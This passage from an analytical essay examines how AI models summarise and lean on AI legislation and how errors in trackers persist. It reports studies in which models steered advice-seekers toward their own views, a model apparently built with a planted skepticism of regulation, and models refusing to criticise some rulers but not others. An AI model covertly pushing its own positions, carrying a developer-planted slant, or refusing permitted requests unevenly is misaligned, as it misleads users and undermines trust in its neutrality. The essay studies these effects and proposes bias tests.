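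The wording of a request can also hide a model's leaning. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. The models argued about equally well for either side when assigned one, but when asked for advice, they steered users toward the models' own positions. Having a model write arguments for and against a bill is therefore a poor test of its neutrality. The result also suggests more caution about tracker features that tell clients why a bill matters to them, since these are closer to advice than plain summaries are.

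A developer could deliberately give a model a leaning on AI regulation. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes output from what appears to be an experimental model built to be skeptical of such regulation. When the model was asked how it differed from other assistants, its answer openly described this aim. The example shows that such a leaning is possible, but not that any commercial model has one.

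A fairly simple, direct test would be to take a real AI bill and write a second version that puts the same duties on chemical manufacturers, with the same thresholds, exemptions and fines. If a model consistently described the AI version as more burdensome, or left out more of its duties, that would be evidence of bias. Researchers could also rewrite the bill so that it applied only to the model's own developer, or only to a competitor.

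### Laws that change the models that read them

This difference has the weakest counterpart in tax law of the four possible ones. Suppose a state made developers liable whenever their models gave false legal advice. Later models might become vague about what any bill requires, including a bill to repeal that law, and the public would get worse information about the law because of the law itself.

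So far there is only indirect evidence that rules affect models in this way. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) argues that developers weigh the risks of a partisan answer, which differ between, for example, China's rules for generative AI and the EU's. A new regulation could therefore change how a model handles contested subjects. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports a study by Meta's Oversight Board in which major AI systems, including American ones, were more likely to refuse to criticize restrictive governments. Claude agreed to make a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to make one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

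These refusals concern criticism of rulers, not descriptions of AI law, and they might come from a model's training text or from a developer's general caution. A refusal is also easier to notice than a slanted summary. But if speech laws in one country can affect what a model writes in another, AI laws might do the same, and people who run a tracker covering many countries would be among the first to notice the effect.

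### What keeps the errors in check

In all four loops, the official text of the law stays the same, so anyone can check a summary against it years later. A false summary of a private meeting, by contrast, may be impossible to correct once the participants forget what they said. Better tools would make checking easier. *AI-Voyager* (2026) describes a system that takes users from a catalogue entry to the exact version of the document that a citation refers to. That would help with both outdated and wrong summaries, but not with a bill already drafted from a faulty one.

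Some readers of AI laws also have a reason to catch errors. A company that faces a large fine will usually pay a lawyer to read the statute, and groups that support or oppose a bill look for mistakes in each other's descriptions. They are less likely to report the errors they find to the tracker, since a company's lawyer is paid to advise the company. They also focus mainly on important bills, so an error about an obscure one could last much longer. In the model, c is probably high for a famous law and close to zero for a bill that dies in committee. A single error about a dead bill does little harm, but many of them can distort counts of what legislatures have proposed.

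People copied each other's mistakes long before language models existed. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that media outlets overstate around 30% of the scientific findings they report. Anyone who relied on the Labor Department's unemployment insurance tables repeated its lawyers' omissions. A fair test of machine summaries would therefore compare their values of u, b and c with those for human summaries. Machines produce far more summaries, which could raise u even if each summary is more accurate. But a model can regenerate 1,000 faulty entries overnight once the cause is found, while a human team might need months to rewrite them.

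Finally, models are improving quickly. Suppose better models cut new errors from three a month to one, while 5% of existing errors are still copied each month. If people still corrected 10% a month, the number of uncorrected errors would eventually fall from 60 to 20. If they trusted the better summaries more and corrected only 8%, it would settle at about 33, and if they corrected only 6%, it would rise to 100.
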